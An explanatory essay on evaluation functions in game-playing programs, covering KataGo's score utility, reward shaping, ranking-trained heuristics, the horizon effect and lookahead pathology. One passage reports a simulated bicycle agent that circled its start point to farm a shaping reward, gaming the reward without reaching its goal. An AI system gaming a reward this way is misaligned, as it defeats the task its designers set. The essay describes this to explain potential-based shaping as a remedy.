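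The network's estimates are averages too. Silver and colleagues train it to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the final result, and the mean result is the estimate that does this. If similar positions led to three wins and one loss, the best estimate would be 0.5 on AlphaZero's scale, where a win is +1 and a loss is −1. If the training data recorded winning margins instead, the network would learn the average margin.

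Even a positive affine transformation can affect this kind of search if nobody adjusts its settings. Multiplying every value by 100 would make V far larger than the second term in KataGo's formula, and the search would hardly explore unless the programmer also multiplied the 1.1 by 100. Adding a constant doesn't affect the search, because it changes every move's total by the same amount.

### Winning margin in Go

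In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and winning by 30 points is worth no more than winning by one. A program could still use the margin to choose between wins. This is harmless under minimax, but if the program averages over outcomes, one large win can outweigh several losses.

Suppose one move leads to a certain win by 1 point, and another gives a 60% chance of winning by 30 and a 40% chance of losing by 5. The average margin is 1 for the safe move and 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 for the gamble. A program that maximises the average margin takes the gamble and loses 40% of the time, though it could have won every time. It would choose the gamble even if the chance of winning were only 18%. A program that judges each move by its worst possible outcome would play safe. This helps explain how the programs that Cohen-Solal trained on final scores could do so well, since their search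 used minimax.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. When it was ahead, it often gave up points it didn't need. Okun reported that it let Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, get within half a point during their 2017 match in Wuzhen. A half-point win by AlphaGo therefore didn't mean that the game had been close. Professionals suspected that this also distorted tests of its strength in handicap games, because AlphaGo might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up if it started with three extra stones.

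*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) suggests this also explains a move in the second game against Lee that commentators called slack. The paper found similar behaviour in a version of AlphaZero for Hex. In one position, every move had an estimated value above 0.99, and the search didn't clearly favour the moves that won fastest. This resembles Leela's aimless play in won endgames, although the Go program gives away points as well as time.

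Ignoring the margin caused more trouble when AlphaGo was behind. In the fourth game, which Lee won, it began making threats that Lee could easily answer. The Go programmer Kierulf notes in *Wishful Thinking* that AlphaGo's play deteriorated sharply once its chance of winning fell, and that these moves lost points or reduced its later opportunities. A player trying to keep the score close would have had reason to avoid them. Averaging may also have contributed, because a threat with one good answer and many bad ones can look promising until the search concentrates on the good answer.

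KataGo's creator wanted a program that would keep playing sensible moves in such positions, so that people could use it to analyse their games and play with handicaps. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, KataGo adds a small bonus for points to the value of winning. If x is the final margin, the total utility is

(+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

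Here b is the width of the board, normally 19, and c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens at both ends, so the bonus always lies between −c and c. An enormous win can't make up for many losses, and any win still scores higher than any loss. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin it currently expects. The curve is steepest there, so a few extra points are worth about as much when KataGo is 40 points ahead as when the game is even.

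With c = 0.4 and x₀ = 0, the earlier choice works out as follows:

| What the program maximises | Certain win by 1 | 60% win by 30, 40% loss by 5 | Chance of the large win needed to prefer the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 100% | 60% | never prefers it |
| Average margin | 1 | 16 | over 17% |
| KataGo's utility | 1.01 | 0.33 | over 89.5% |

KataGo plays safe here, but it would accept a 10% risk of losing for the chance to win by 30 points instead of 1. Its utility is therefore not a positive affine transformation of the true utility. Wu accepted a small distortion of the objective to get moves that are more useful to human players.

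KataGo also uses points without changing its objective. During training, its network predicts the final score and which player will own each intersection on the board, as well as the winner. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, while the result alone does not. Wu found that these extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient. Nobody has to decide how much winning probability a point is worth, because the network only has to predict the score and ownership.

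### Rewards collected along the way

So far, all the value has come at the end of the game. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It may receive a reward after every step, and it tries to maximise the total. Later rewards often count for less because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. If the only real reward is for reaching a distant goal, an untrained program may rarely receive it, so programmers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

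In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting rewards while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

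Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle moving along a row of four places, with the goal beyond the last. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal gives 100. If each step forwards between places also earns a bonus of 3, a step forwards gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth, so the reward for reaching the goal no longer gives it a reason to finish.

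Klassen's lecture presents a solution that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, the textbook's co-author, published in 1999. They give each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and add a bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the potential in the example rises by 3 from each place to the next. With γ = 1, a step forwards adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3, so a round trip still loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

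To see why this works in general, follow any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_T and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γφ(s₁) and the second contributes −γφ(s₁), so they cancel. Every other potential between the start and the end cancels in the same way, leaving

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total bonus is −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the program starts, not on what it does. Every path from the same start gets the same bonus, so the average totals for all policies, or ways of choosing actions, change by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal. If the task never ends, the result also holds when γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀφ(s_T) shrinks to zero.

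The γ inside the bonus is necessary. Without it, a program with γ = 0.9 that moved from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 and straight back would gain 3 and then lose only 2.7 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.3 on each trip.

The condition on final states matters in a game like chess. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5, there is no discounting, and the potential is 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material. A player who wins a queen and then stalemates the opponent would get 1.4, which is 0.5 for the draw plus a bonus of 0.9 for the queen. A checkmate with level material would get only 1. Setting the potential of every finished game to 0 cancels the queen bonus on the last move.

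*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends these results by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave and colleagues (2021) devised a measure of the distance between two reward functions that ignores differences that never affect the best policy. They proved that this distance gives an upper limit on how much a program can lose by maximising one reward in place of the other, and found in experiments that it predicted how well training would go.

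A potential, much like an evaluation function, gives every state a number that estimates how promising it is. The ideal potential, as Klassen notes, would be each state's true value under the best play, because the program could then find the best action by looking one step ahead. A bad potential may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best, because every bonus is eventually cancelled out.

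A search that stops early loses this protection. If the program adds up real rewards and bonuses for only d steps, the total bonus is γᵈφ(s_d) − φ(s₀). The second term is the same for every path, but the first depends on the state where the search stops. The program therefore chooses as if it had used φ as the evaluation function at that depth, and an error in φ can change its move.

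## What should the estimate track before the game is over?

Under perfect play, every unfinished chess position is already a win, a draw or a loss. Yet Russell and Norvig's textbook says an evaluation should correlate with the chances of winning, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* uses the same phrase. Any chance between 0 and 1 must come from what we don't know about the position or from the mistakes players will make.

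### What "chance of winning" can mean

The textbook treats the chance as a frequency among similar positions. Suppose that of all the endgames we have seen with two pawns against one, 82% ended in a win for the side with two, 16% in a draw and 2% in a loss. The estimate for any such endgame is then

0.82 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.90

Because a draw counts as half a win, the estimate is an expected score, not a probability of winning. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) makes the same distinction.

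The figure also depends on which features we use to group positions. If we separated the endgames where the kings are close to the pawns from the rest, we would get two different numbers instead of 0.90. If the features described the whole position, each group would contain one position, and under perfect play its score would be 0, 0.5 or 1. On this view, the uncertainty comes entirely from what the features leave out.

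Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, used this definition for the Othello program Logistello. The evaluation was the probability that a position with certain features is won, assuming best play by both sides from there on. Nobody could compute best play for most positions, so Buro labelled about 2.5 million of them with the results of the games they came from, using searches to correct endgames and obvious mistakes. He then fitted the curve

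P(win) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is a weighted sum of the features. The curve is S-shaped, with a value of 0.5 at x = 0, and it levels off near 0 and 1.

Buro avoided relying on expert games. Strong Othello players all fight for the features they know are important, such as corners, so neither side usually gets far ahead on them, and a statistical fit would give those features little weight. He instead used about 60,000 games played by early versions of Logistello and another program. These programs sometimes lost a corner by mistake, so their games provided evidence of what a corner is worth. Ban's *Automatic Learning of Evaluation, with Applications to Computer Chess* fitted a chess evaluation to the results of games by masters and other programs. A top-rated program used the method for ten years and won several world championships.

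In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (1987), Abramson and Korf proposed that a position's evaluation should be the average result if both sides played at random from there. The exact average weights each finished game by the probability of reaching it. If White has two moves and Black has three replies to each, every final position has a probability of 1/6. Abramson and Korf's case for assuming random play in a game like chess is that the program uses the evaluation only where it has stopped searching and has no information about what follows. They also relied on the common belief that a strong position should be easier for any player to win, even one who moves at random.

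Abramson and Korf checked this on games small enough to search completely. In noughts and crosses, choosing the move with the best average made about a sixth as many errors as a standard evaluation that counted open lines. In Othello on a 4×4 board, it made about a third as many errors as an evaluation that gave each square a weight. On the full Othello board, a program that estimated the average from up to about a thousand random games beat one that used weighted squares 48–2, with neither side looking ahead. The sampling program sometimes took an hour over a move, while its opponent took at most two seconds. Abramson and Korf then used the samples to fit new weights for the squares, which gave a fast evaluation that played as well as the experts' versions.

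They also stated that random averages lead to optimal decisions in trees where every position has the same number of moves and every line has the same length. This presumably holds on average, when chance decides which final positions are wins, but it can't be true of every such tree. If one of White's moves allows three replies that all draw, and another allows two that lose for Black and one that wins, the averages for White are 0.5 and 0.67, but White should take the draw.

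### Chances between players of a given strength

A chance of winning can also mean the share of points that particular players would score from a position. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that the average score of two equally strong players follows almost the same S-shaped curve as Buro's, with x equal to the chess program's evaluation multiplied by a constant. When one player is much stronger, the curve shifts sideways, so the stronger player expects more than half a point from a level position.

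The curve is steeper for stronger players. An extra pawn makes little difference between beginners but nearly decides a game between the best players in the world. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) fitted the curve to over 100,000 moves from games between players rated about 2000 on the Elo scale, the level of a strong club player. For them, being a pawn ahead gave an expected score of about 70%, the same as being rated 150 points above the opponent.

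The Stockfish team now defines the engine's scores this way. According to the team's announcement, since version 15.1 a score of +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and no longer refers to the value of a pawn. The developers calculate the scale from games that Stockfish plays against itself with about a minute per side. A score of 0.00 means a draw is almost certain, and the team expects this to become more accurate as programs improve.

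NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a change to Stockfish in which the developers refitted its evaluation scale to two million recent games. A position that had scored 0.78 now scores about 1.00. On the new curve, a position scored 0.00 ends in a draw nearly 99% of the time, at the amount of material used for the fit. The update changed only the displayed numbers, not the moves Stockfish chooses.

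At +1.00, Stockfish wins about half its games against itself and draws nearly all the rest, so its expected score is about 0.75. The chess site Lichess uses a curve based on games between people, which gives only 0.59 for the same evaluation. According to *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, that curve comes from players rated 2300 on Lichess and underestimates how often grandmasters convert an advantage. Part of the gap may also come from changes in the units, since different versions of Stockfish scale a pawn differently.

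### When the meanings disagree

Suppose White can take a draw or set a trap. After the trap, Black has 30 legal replies, of which one wins and 29 lose. The expected score for White depends on who is choosing Black's reply:

| Who replies for Black | Trap | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strong player, who finds the winning reply 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Weak player, who finds it 40% of the time | 0.6 | 0.5 |
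| Random player | 0.97 | 0.5 |

A program that judges positions by the results of random or weak play sets the trap, while one that judges them by the results of strong or perfect play takes the draw. Searching one ply further would reveal the winning reply, but there may be another trap just past the new limit.

The perfect-play value has a different drawback. It gives all theoretically drawn positions the same score, even if Black could hold one easily and would have to find ten difficult moves to hold another. Jansen notes in *Using Knowledge About the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* that a player can get more than the perfect-play result only if the opponent makes a mistake. To choose well among drawn positions, a program therefore needs some estimate of where mistakes are likely.

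Most chess programs make inconsistent assumptions about how well the players will play. Minimax assumes perfect replies as far as the search goes, but the evaluation then predicts what will happen between players who make mistakes. The inconsistency matters less as the players get stronger, because results between near-perfect players approach the true values. AlphaZero and Leela use their own games as the standard, so their estimates change as they improve. Stockfish relies partly on Leela's estimates. For version 19, the Stockfish team trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored.

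### Keeping the value constant along best play

In 1986 Christensen and Korf proposed a test that doesn't involve probabilities. They asked for an evaluation with two properties:

- In a finished game, it equals the true result.
- In any other position, it stays the same when the player to move makes the best move.

An evaluation with both properties guarantees perfect play. One ply before the end, the best move leads to a finished game, and the evaluation equals the result of that game. Two plies before the end, the best move leads to one of these correctly scored positions, so the evaluation is again correct. The same reasoning applies at every earlier ply, so the evaluation equals the minimax value of every position, and a program needs to look only one ply ahead.

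Neither property is enough on its own. An evaluation that scores every position 0 stays constant along best play, but a program using it would choose moves at random. An evaluation that is exact for finished games could still give any number to unfinished ones. Together, the two properties are slightly stricter than perfect play requires, because changing all the values while preserving their order would lead to the same moves.

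Piece counts show why an estimate should stay constant when both sides play well. In checkers a player usually loses by running out of pieces, and in Othello the player with more discs at the end wins, so the count ranks finished games correctly in both (apart from checkers games in which a player still has pieces but can't move). Christensen and Korf observed that the count is a good guide during play only in checkers. A captured checkers piece leaves the board for good, so a player who is two pieces ahead and plays sensibly will normally stay ahead. In Othello, captured discs change colour and can change back, and a single move may turn over a whole line. A player with many discs mid-game often has few safe moves and may soon have to give up a corner. The lead in discs can therefore change sides even when both players play well.

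An Othello program needs to predict the disc count at the end of the game. Buro later trained Logistello on the final difference in discs, and *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, by Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, reports that this version played significantly better than the one trained on wins and losses. The newer version also used thousands of board patterns as features, so the change of target may not explain all of the improvement.

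No one can supply a chess evaluation with both properties, because that would solve the game. But a program can measure how far its evaluation is from being constant. It evaluates a position directly, searches a few plies, and compares the two values. If they differ, it adjusts the weights to bring the direct evaluation closer to the value from the search, which is usually more accurate. Christensen and Korf used this method to learn relative values for the chess pieces.

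Beal and Smith later learned piece values by a related method, which moves each estimate towards the estimates that follow it in the same game. They trained a chess program five times on games against itself. According to Gomboc and colleagues, programs using each of the five sets of values won a match against one using the conventional values from chess books.

A program that learns by making its estimates agree needs something fixed to learn from, because otherwise it could make them all agree by reducing every weight to zero. Samuel prevented this in his checkers program by keeping the value of a piece advantage fixed while the other weights changed. Beal and Smith's program used the results of finished games as its fixed reference.

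### Is correlation the right test?

An evaluation can correlate strongly with the chances of winning, as the textbook requires, and still lead to the wrong move every time. In the table, White has two possible moves in each of three situations, and two evaluations score the resulting positions.

| Situation | Move | True chance of winning | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White is far ahead | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
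| White is far ahead | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The game is level | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| The game is level | 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| White is far behind | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| White is far behind | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Over the six positions, evaluation A has a correlation of 0.98 with the true chances but always ranks move 2, the worse move, higher, while evaluation B has a correlation of only 0.10 and always ranks the better move higher. Most of the variation in the true chances is between the three situations, and White can't change which situation it is in. Evaluation A gets that variation right but gets the differences between moves wrong. A low average error doesn't guarantee good choices either, and learned rewards have the same problem.

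Evaluation A's mistakes are at least small. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the true chance, the chosen move can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the evaluation might underrate the best move and overrate another by 0.1 each. This limit depends on the largest error among the positions the program compares, so a correlation over a large collection of positions can't guarantee it.

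Evaluation B would be useless in a deeper search because it gives 0.60 to both a nearly lost position and a nearly won one, and a search that reached both would treat them as equal. How an evaluation ranks two positions therefore matters only if both can turn up in the same search. Such positions may be several moves apart, but they seldom come from unrelated games.

Since minimax uses only the order of positions, Gomboc and colleagues argue that a test should ignore the distances between their scores. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of positions:

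τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

In the example above, evaluation A puts 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order and 3 in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is 0.6. Evaluation B gets 6 right and 3 wrong, with 6 ties, so its tau is 0.2. Tau is also higher for the evaluation that leads to bad choices, because tau counts pairs from different situations along with the pairs White has to choose between.

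Tau was still useful in practice. Gomboc and colleagues took 649,698 positions from published games, each judged by a strong player on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to one for White. They compared these judgements with the scores of the chess program Crafty. Agreement, measured by tau, rose from 0.21 when Crafty searched one ply to 0.64 at ten plies. Programs generally play better when they search deeper, so this suggested that tau measures something relevant to playing strength.

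They then adjusted 11 of Crafty's weights to increase tau. With arbitrary starting values for those weights, the program scored 2% in 400 games against the normal version, which its author had tuned by hand over years. After 300 rounds of adjustment, it scored 51%.

But when Gomboc and colleagues started from the hand-tuned weights, tau went up and the program got worse. After 50 rounds it scored 52.5% in a 60-game match with the normal version, and after 125 rounds it scored 34%. The tuning had put a great deal of weight on the safety of the program's own king and none on the safety of the opponent's. They blamed the mix of positions. The collection had 154,902 positions in which White had a decisive advantage but only 37,980 in which Black was slightly better, so the tuning could raise tau by improving on the common types while getting worse on the rare ones. When they used equal numbers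 of each type, the problem went away.

The developers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had run into a similar problem when they tuned their program to choose the same moves as grandmasters. They found that maximising agreement was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly.

### The rate of heuristic flaw

A more direct test would count only the misorderings that can turn a win into a loss. In the 1980s, Chi and Nau, in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, defined one for games without draws. Take two positions, m and n, that the same player could move to. The rate of heuristic flaw is

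Pr(n is won, given that m is lost and e(m) ≥ e(n))

This rate is the probability that, when the evaluation scores a lost position at least as high as another position, the other position is a win. It doesn't count the order of two lost positions as a flaw, because that order makes no difference. Chi and Nau stated that if the rate is zero for the positions at the bottom of a search, a program using minimax will always move to a won position when there is one.

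To measure the rate, you need to know which positions are really won, so Chi and Nau used small boards of kalah, a game in which the players capture stones. Their evaluation function was the difference in captured stones. Starting from 1,000 random boards, they made four random moves on each and compared the positions that could come next. They found 905 pairs in which the evaluation scored a lost position at least as high as the alternative. The alternative was won in 238 of these pairs, or 26%. The rate was 23% when they let the game continue after a player ran out of moves, and 30% when they removed a rule that grants extra turns.

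Chi and Nau expected minimax to do worse as the rate increased. They compared it with the product rule, which treats two evaluations p and q as independent chances of winning and gives the player who can choose between them a chance of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). In the version of kalah with the lowest rate, minimax played better at five of the six search depths they tried, and neither method was clearly better at the sixth. In the version with the highest rate, the product rule played better at all six. These results fit their prediction, though three variants of one game are not much evidence for a general rule.

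For larger games we can sometimes judge the rate without solving them. Suppose two chess positions are identical except that White has an extra knight in one. If the position with the extra knight is lost for White, the other is almost certainly lost too. An evaluation that gives a knight any positive value will order such pairs correctly.

### Training an estimate to rank

If choosing well depends on the order of the options, a learning program might do better to learn that order directly. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*. They studied planning problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes to marked squares. These problems have no opponent. The program looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost, and its estimate, called a heuristic, normally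 predicts the remaining cost.

The program keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest score. Greedy search uses the heuristic h as the score, while A* search uses g + h, where g is the cost of getting to the state. Chrestien and colleagues call a heuristic a perfect ranking if, along some cheapest path, the next state always has a strictly lower score than every other state on the list. They proved that a search explores only the states on a cheapest path if and only if its heuristic is a perfect ranking.

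Knowing the true remaining cost is not always enough to find a lowest-cost solution efficiently. Suppose one action costs 10 and leads to a state with a remaining cost of 1, while another costs 1 and leads to a state with a remaining cost of 2. Greedy search using the true remaining costs takes the first action, for a total cost of 11 instead of 3. A* avoids this mistake, but if a puzzle has many lowest-cost solutions, the states along them all get the same score and A* may explore a large number of them.

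Heuristics are usually trained to minimise the squared error of their cost estimates on the states along known solutions. The network then learns nothing about states off those paths, and if it gives them low scores, the search will explore them instead. Chrestien and colleagues instead penalised the network whenever a state on the solution path scored worse than an alternative on the list. They also tried a simpler ranking that only required scores to fall from one state to the next along the path. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that A* solved, using the hardest size where they tested several.

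| Puzzle | Trained to estimate cost | Trained to rank states along the path | Trained to rank the path above alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 92 | 100 | 98 |
| N-Puzzle | 83 | 88 | 89 |
| Spanner | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| Maze with teleports, 60×60 | 32 | 35 | 49 |
| Sliding puzzle, 7×7 | 32 | 36 | 39 |

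Ranking beat cost estimation in every puzzle. The middle column helps separate two reasons for this, because it uses the same states as the cost estimates and changes only what the network has to learn about them. In Elevators, most of the gain came from ranking itself, while in Sokoban and the maze, more of it came from including states off the path.

The advantage was smaller with greedy search. Although Chrestien and colleagues describe ranking as always better, the heuristic they designed for greedy search only tied with cost estimation in four of the eight kinds of puzzle. The ranking also has to suit the search that will use it. When A* used the heuristic trained for greedy search, it solved 37% of the largest mazes instead of 49%. Multiplying h by ten can change which state A* explores next, because A* adds h to the cost of the path so far, but it has no effect on greedy search. With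 ranking, h also no longer indicates how far away the goal is.

Game programmers have also trained evaluations by comparison. Tesauro taught a backgammon network to prefer the positions that experts had moved to over the ones they had passed up. Gomboc and colleagues report that this network outperformed an earlier system that compared the positions before and after each move. Tesauro later applied the method to Deep Blue and found that its 1996 evaluation gave too little weight to king safety. The Deep Blue team raised those weights before the 1997 rematch with Kasparov.

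Buro objected that an evaluation trained to imitate moves has no fixed scale. If a programmer trains separate weights for the opening and the endgame, the two sets may differ by an arbitrary constant, which matters when a search compares positions from both phases. Buro's estimates of the probability of winning avoid this problem, because 0.7 means the same thing at every stage of the game.

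## Does deeper search repair a partly wrong evaluation or magnify its errors?

In the small game at the start, one more ply of search corrected a bad evaluation because it reached the end of the game. Usually a deeper search still stops before the end and relies on estimates of later positions. Searching deeper nearly always improves play in chess, but in some games it makes play worse.

### The horizon effect

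Suppose a chess program playing White searches three plies and counts material. Black's pawns have trapped a white bishop and will capture it next move. If White plays a quiet move, the search finds the capture and returns −3. But White can also push a pawn to attack a knight. Black captures the pawn, White makes another move, and the search stops with the bishop still on the board. That line scores −1, so the program gives up the pawn. Black then takes the bishop anyway, and White is down the equivalent of four pawns instead of three.

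Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, called this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he traced it to how the evaluation interacts with the rule for stopping the search. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* describes a similar example from Berliner's thesis, in which any human player can tell that Black's pawns will win a white bishop. In a definition quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs in 1992.

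Searching deeper moves the horizon further away but doesn't remove it. A five-ply search would find the loss of the bishop after one delaying move, but White may have two such moves, and each adds two plies, so the program may give up two pawns instead of one. With a deep enough search, the program often runs out of useful delays. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing* (1988), cites a later finding by Berliner that the horizon effect seldom changes the move a program plays if the search is deep enough.

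### Searching until the position is quiet

The usual repair is quiescence search, which develops Shannon's idea of following forcing lines before applying the formula. When the program reaches its depth limit, it keeps searching captures, and sometimes replies to check, until no important ones remain. In the bishop example, it would search Black's capture of the bishop and score the pawn push at −4, so it would keep the pawn.

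This works only for losses that the extra search can reach. If Black still needed a quiet pawn move to trap the bishop, a search that followed only captures would miss the threat, and the program might again give up a pawn to delay it.

Whether a position is quiet also depends on the evaluation. Kaindl calls a position n-ply-quiescent if evaluating it directly gives the same value as searching n plies below it. The bishop position is not quiet under an evaluation that counts only the pieces on the board, but it would be under one that counted trapped pieces as lost. Kaindl's definition is close to Christensen and Korf's condition that the value stay constant along best play, except that it compares the evaluation with a short search instead of the true result.

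Extending the search also takes more computation. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories, once made it count each capture as half a ply, so it searched lines with many captures more deeply. According to Kaindl, Thompson reversed the change after bad experiences in several games. Programs often use captures to show that a move is bad, and the change made each of these refutations take more computation.

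### How minimax can multiply errors

Errors can also grow with depth when they are scattered at random. Consider a game without draws in which every position offers two moves. The evaluation says only whether a position is won or lost for the player to move, and it is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, worked out how often a one-ply search would misjudge each kind of position:

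| Position, for the player to move | What makes the search wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves win | Errors about both moves | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| One move wins | An error about the winning move and none about the other | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both moves lose | An error about either move | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |

In a lost position, searching is less reliable than evaluating the position directly, because if the evaluation mistakes even one losing move for a win, minimax assumes the player will choose it. Any game that both players can win contains lost positions. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect all interesting games to have positions where searching deeper adds error.

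Over several plies, these errors can build up or die out. Suppose that every won position has exactly one winning move. Let a be the chance that a lost position looks won, and b the chance that a won position looks lost. Searching one more ply changes them to

a′ = 1 − (1 − b)²

b′ = a(1 − b)

The first formula applies because both moves from a lost position lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and misjudging either of them is enough to misjudge the lost position. The second applies because a won position is misjudged only if the winning move looks bad and the losing move does not look good. Starting with a = b = 0.1 gives the following results. The last column is the chance that a program in a won position chooses the winning move, if it breaks ties at random.

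| Plies searched | Lost position looks won | Won position looks lost | Chooses the winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 86% |
| 3 | 32% | 14% | 83% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% | 77% |
| 5 | 47% | 19% | 73% |
| 6 | 35% | 38% | 67% |

In lookahead pathology, which Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered independently around 1980, each extra ply of search makes a program's choice worse until the search reaches the end of the game. A program that could search that far would choose correctly every time, but one that can't would do best to look only one ply ahead.

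The result depends on how many moves win and on the errors being independent. If both moves won in every won position, two plies of search would reduce the error in a lost position from 10% to about 2%.

### Pearl's game

The first examples of pathology were in abstract trees with random errors. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then found it in a game with real rules and a sensible evaluation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented the game to study search efficiency.

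The board is a grid of squares, each containing a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who made the last move wins; otherwise the opponent wins. Nau gave each square a 38.2% chance of being a 1. With a higher or lower chance, the same player would almost always have a forced win in a long game.

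The evaluation counts the 1s left on the board. More 1s do make a win for the last player more likely, but their arrangement matters too. Both of these boards have two 1s and two moves left:

| Board | First player's options | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Top row 1 0, bottom row 1 0 | Keep a column of two 1s or a column of two 0s | First player |
| Top row 1 0, bottom row 0 1 | Keep either column, each with one 1 | Last player |

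Nau calculated how often minimax would choose correctly between a winning move and a losing one. The table gives the percentages for games with 7, 10 and 13 moves left. The last column is for a modified game in which neighbouring boards tend to be similarly strong. Its figures come from simulations in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983).

| Plies searched | Pearl's game, 7 left | Pearl's game, 10 left | Pearl's game, 13 left | Modified game, 13 left |
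|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 61.6 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 92.6 |
| 3 | 77.3 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 94.3 |
| 5 | 80.6 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 94.7 |
| 6 | 100 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 95.9 |
| 7 | 100 | 65.6 | 58.1 | 96.5 |
| 8 | – | 58.1 | 57.4 | 97.6 |
| 9 | – | 100 | 57.0 | 98.1 |
| 10 | – | 100 | 59.2 | 98.5 |
| 11 | – | – | 52.1 | 98.6 |
| 12 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
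| 13 | – | – | 100 | 100 |

Deeper search helps with 7 moves left, but with 13 left it mostly hurts until the search stops one move from the end. At that point each board has two squares, and the last player wins if either contains a 1, so the count ranks every board correctly. One move earlier, each board has four squares, and a count of 2 could mean a win or a loss. Taking maxima and minima up the tree from these boards nearly always gives exactly 2. The program then chooses between tied moves at random, which is why an 11-ply search is right only 52.1% of the time.

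In a 1983 paper, Nau proved a more general result about such ties. It applies if each position has enough moves and the evaluation's highest possible score occurs often enough, whatever scores the neighbouring positions get. Searching deeper, without reaching the end of the game, then makes it more likely that every move will get that highest score.

### Why chess escapes

In chess, searching deeper clearly improves play. Thompson ran a tournament between versions of Belle that used the same evaluation and searched from three to eight plies before quiescence search. Their ratings rose with depth from 1091 to 2320, or about 250 Elo points per ply, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½. Researchers have given several explanations for the difference between chess and Pearl's game.

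One explanation is that chess evaluations might be more accurate near the end of the game, so a deeper search would use better information. Nau pointed out that evaluations also become more accurate near the end of Pearl's game. A program that looks one ply ahead in that game is right 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 85% with five left, but searching deeper still makes its decisions worse. Pearl calculated that, in games of this type, the error would have to fall by more than half with each extra ply to prevent pathology. Nau added that chess evaluations of the time were notoriously inaccurate in the endgame.

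Pearl's own explanation was that real games can end early. A checkmate ten plies ahead gives the search an exact value, and Pearl showed that scattering such endings through a random tree removes the pathology. But in Kaindl's statistics from the chess program Merlin, finished games usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions at the bottom of a search and seldom reached 1%. Deeper search also helps when it finds no finished games.

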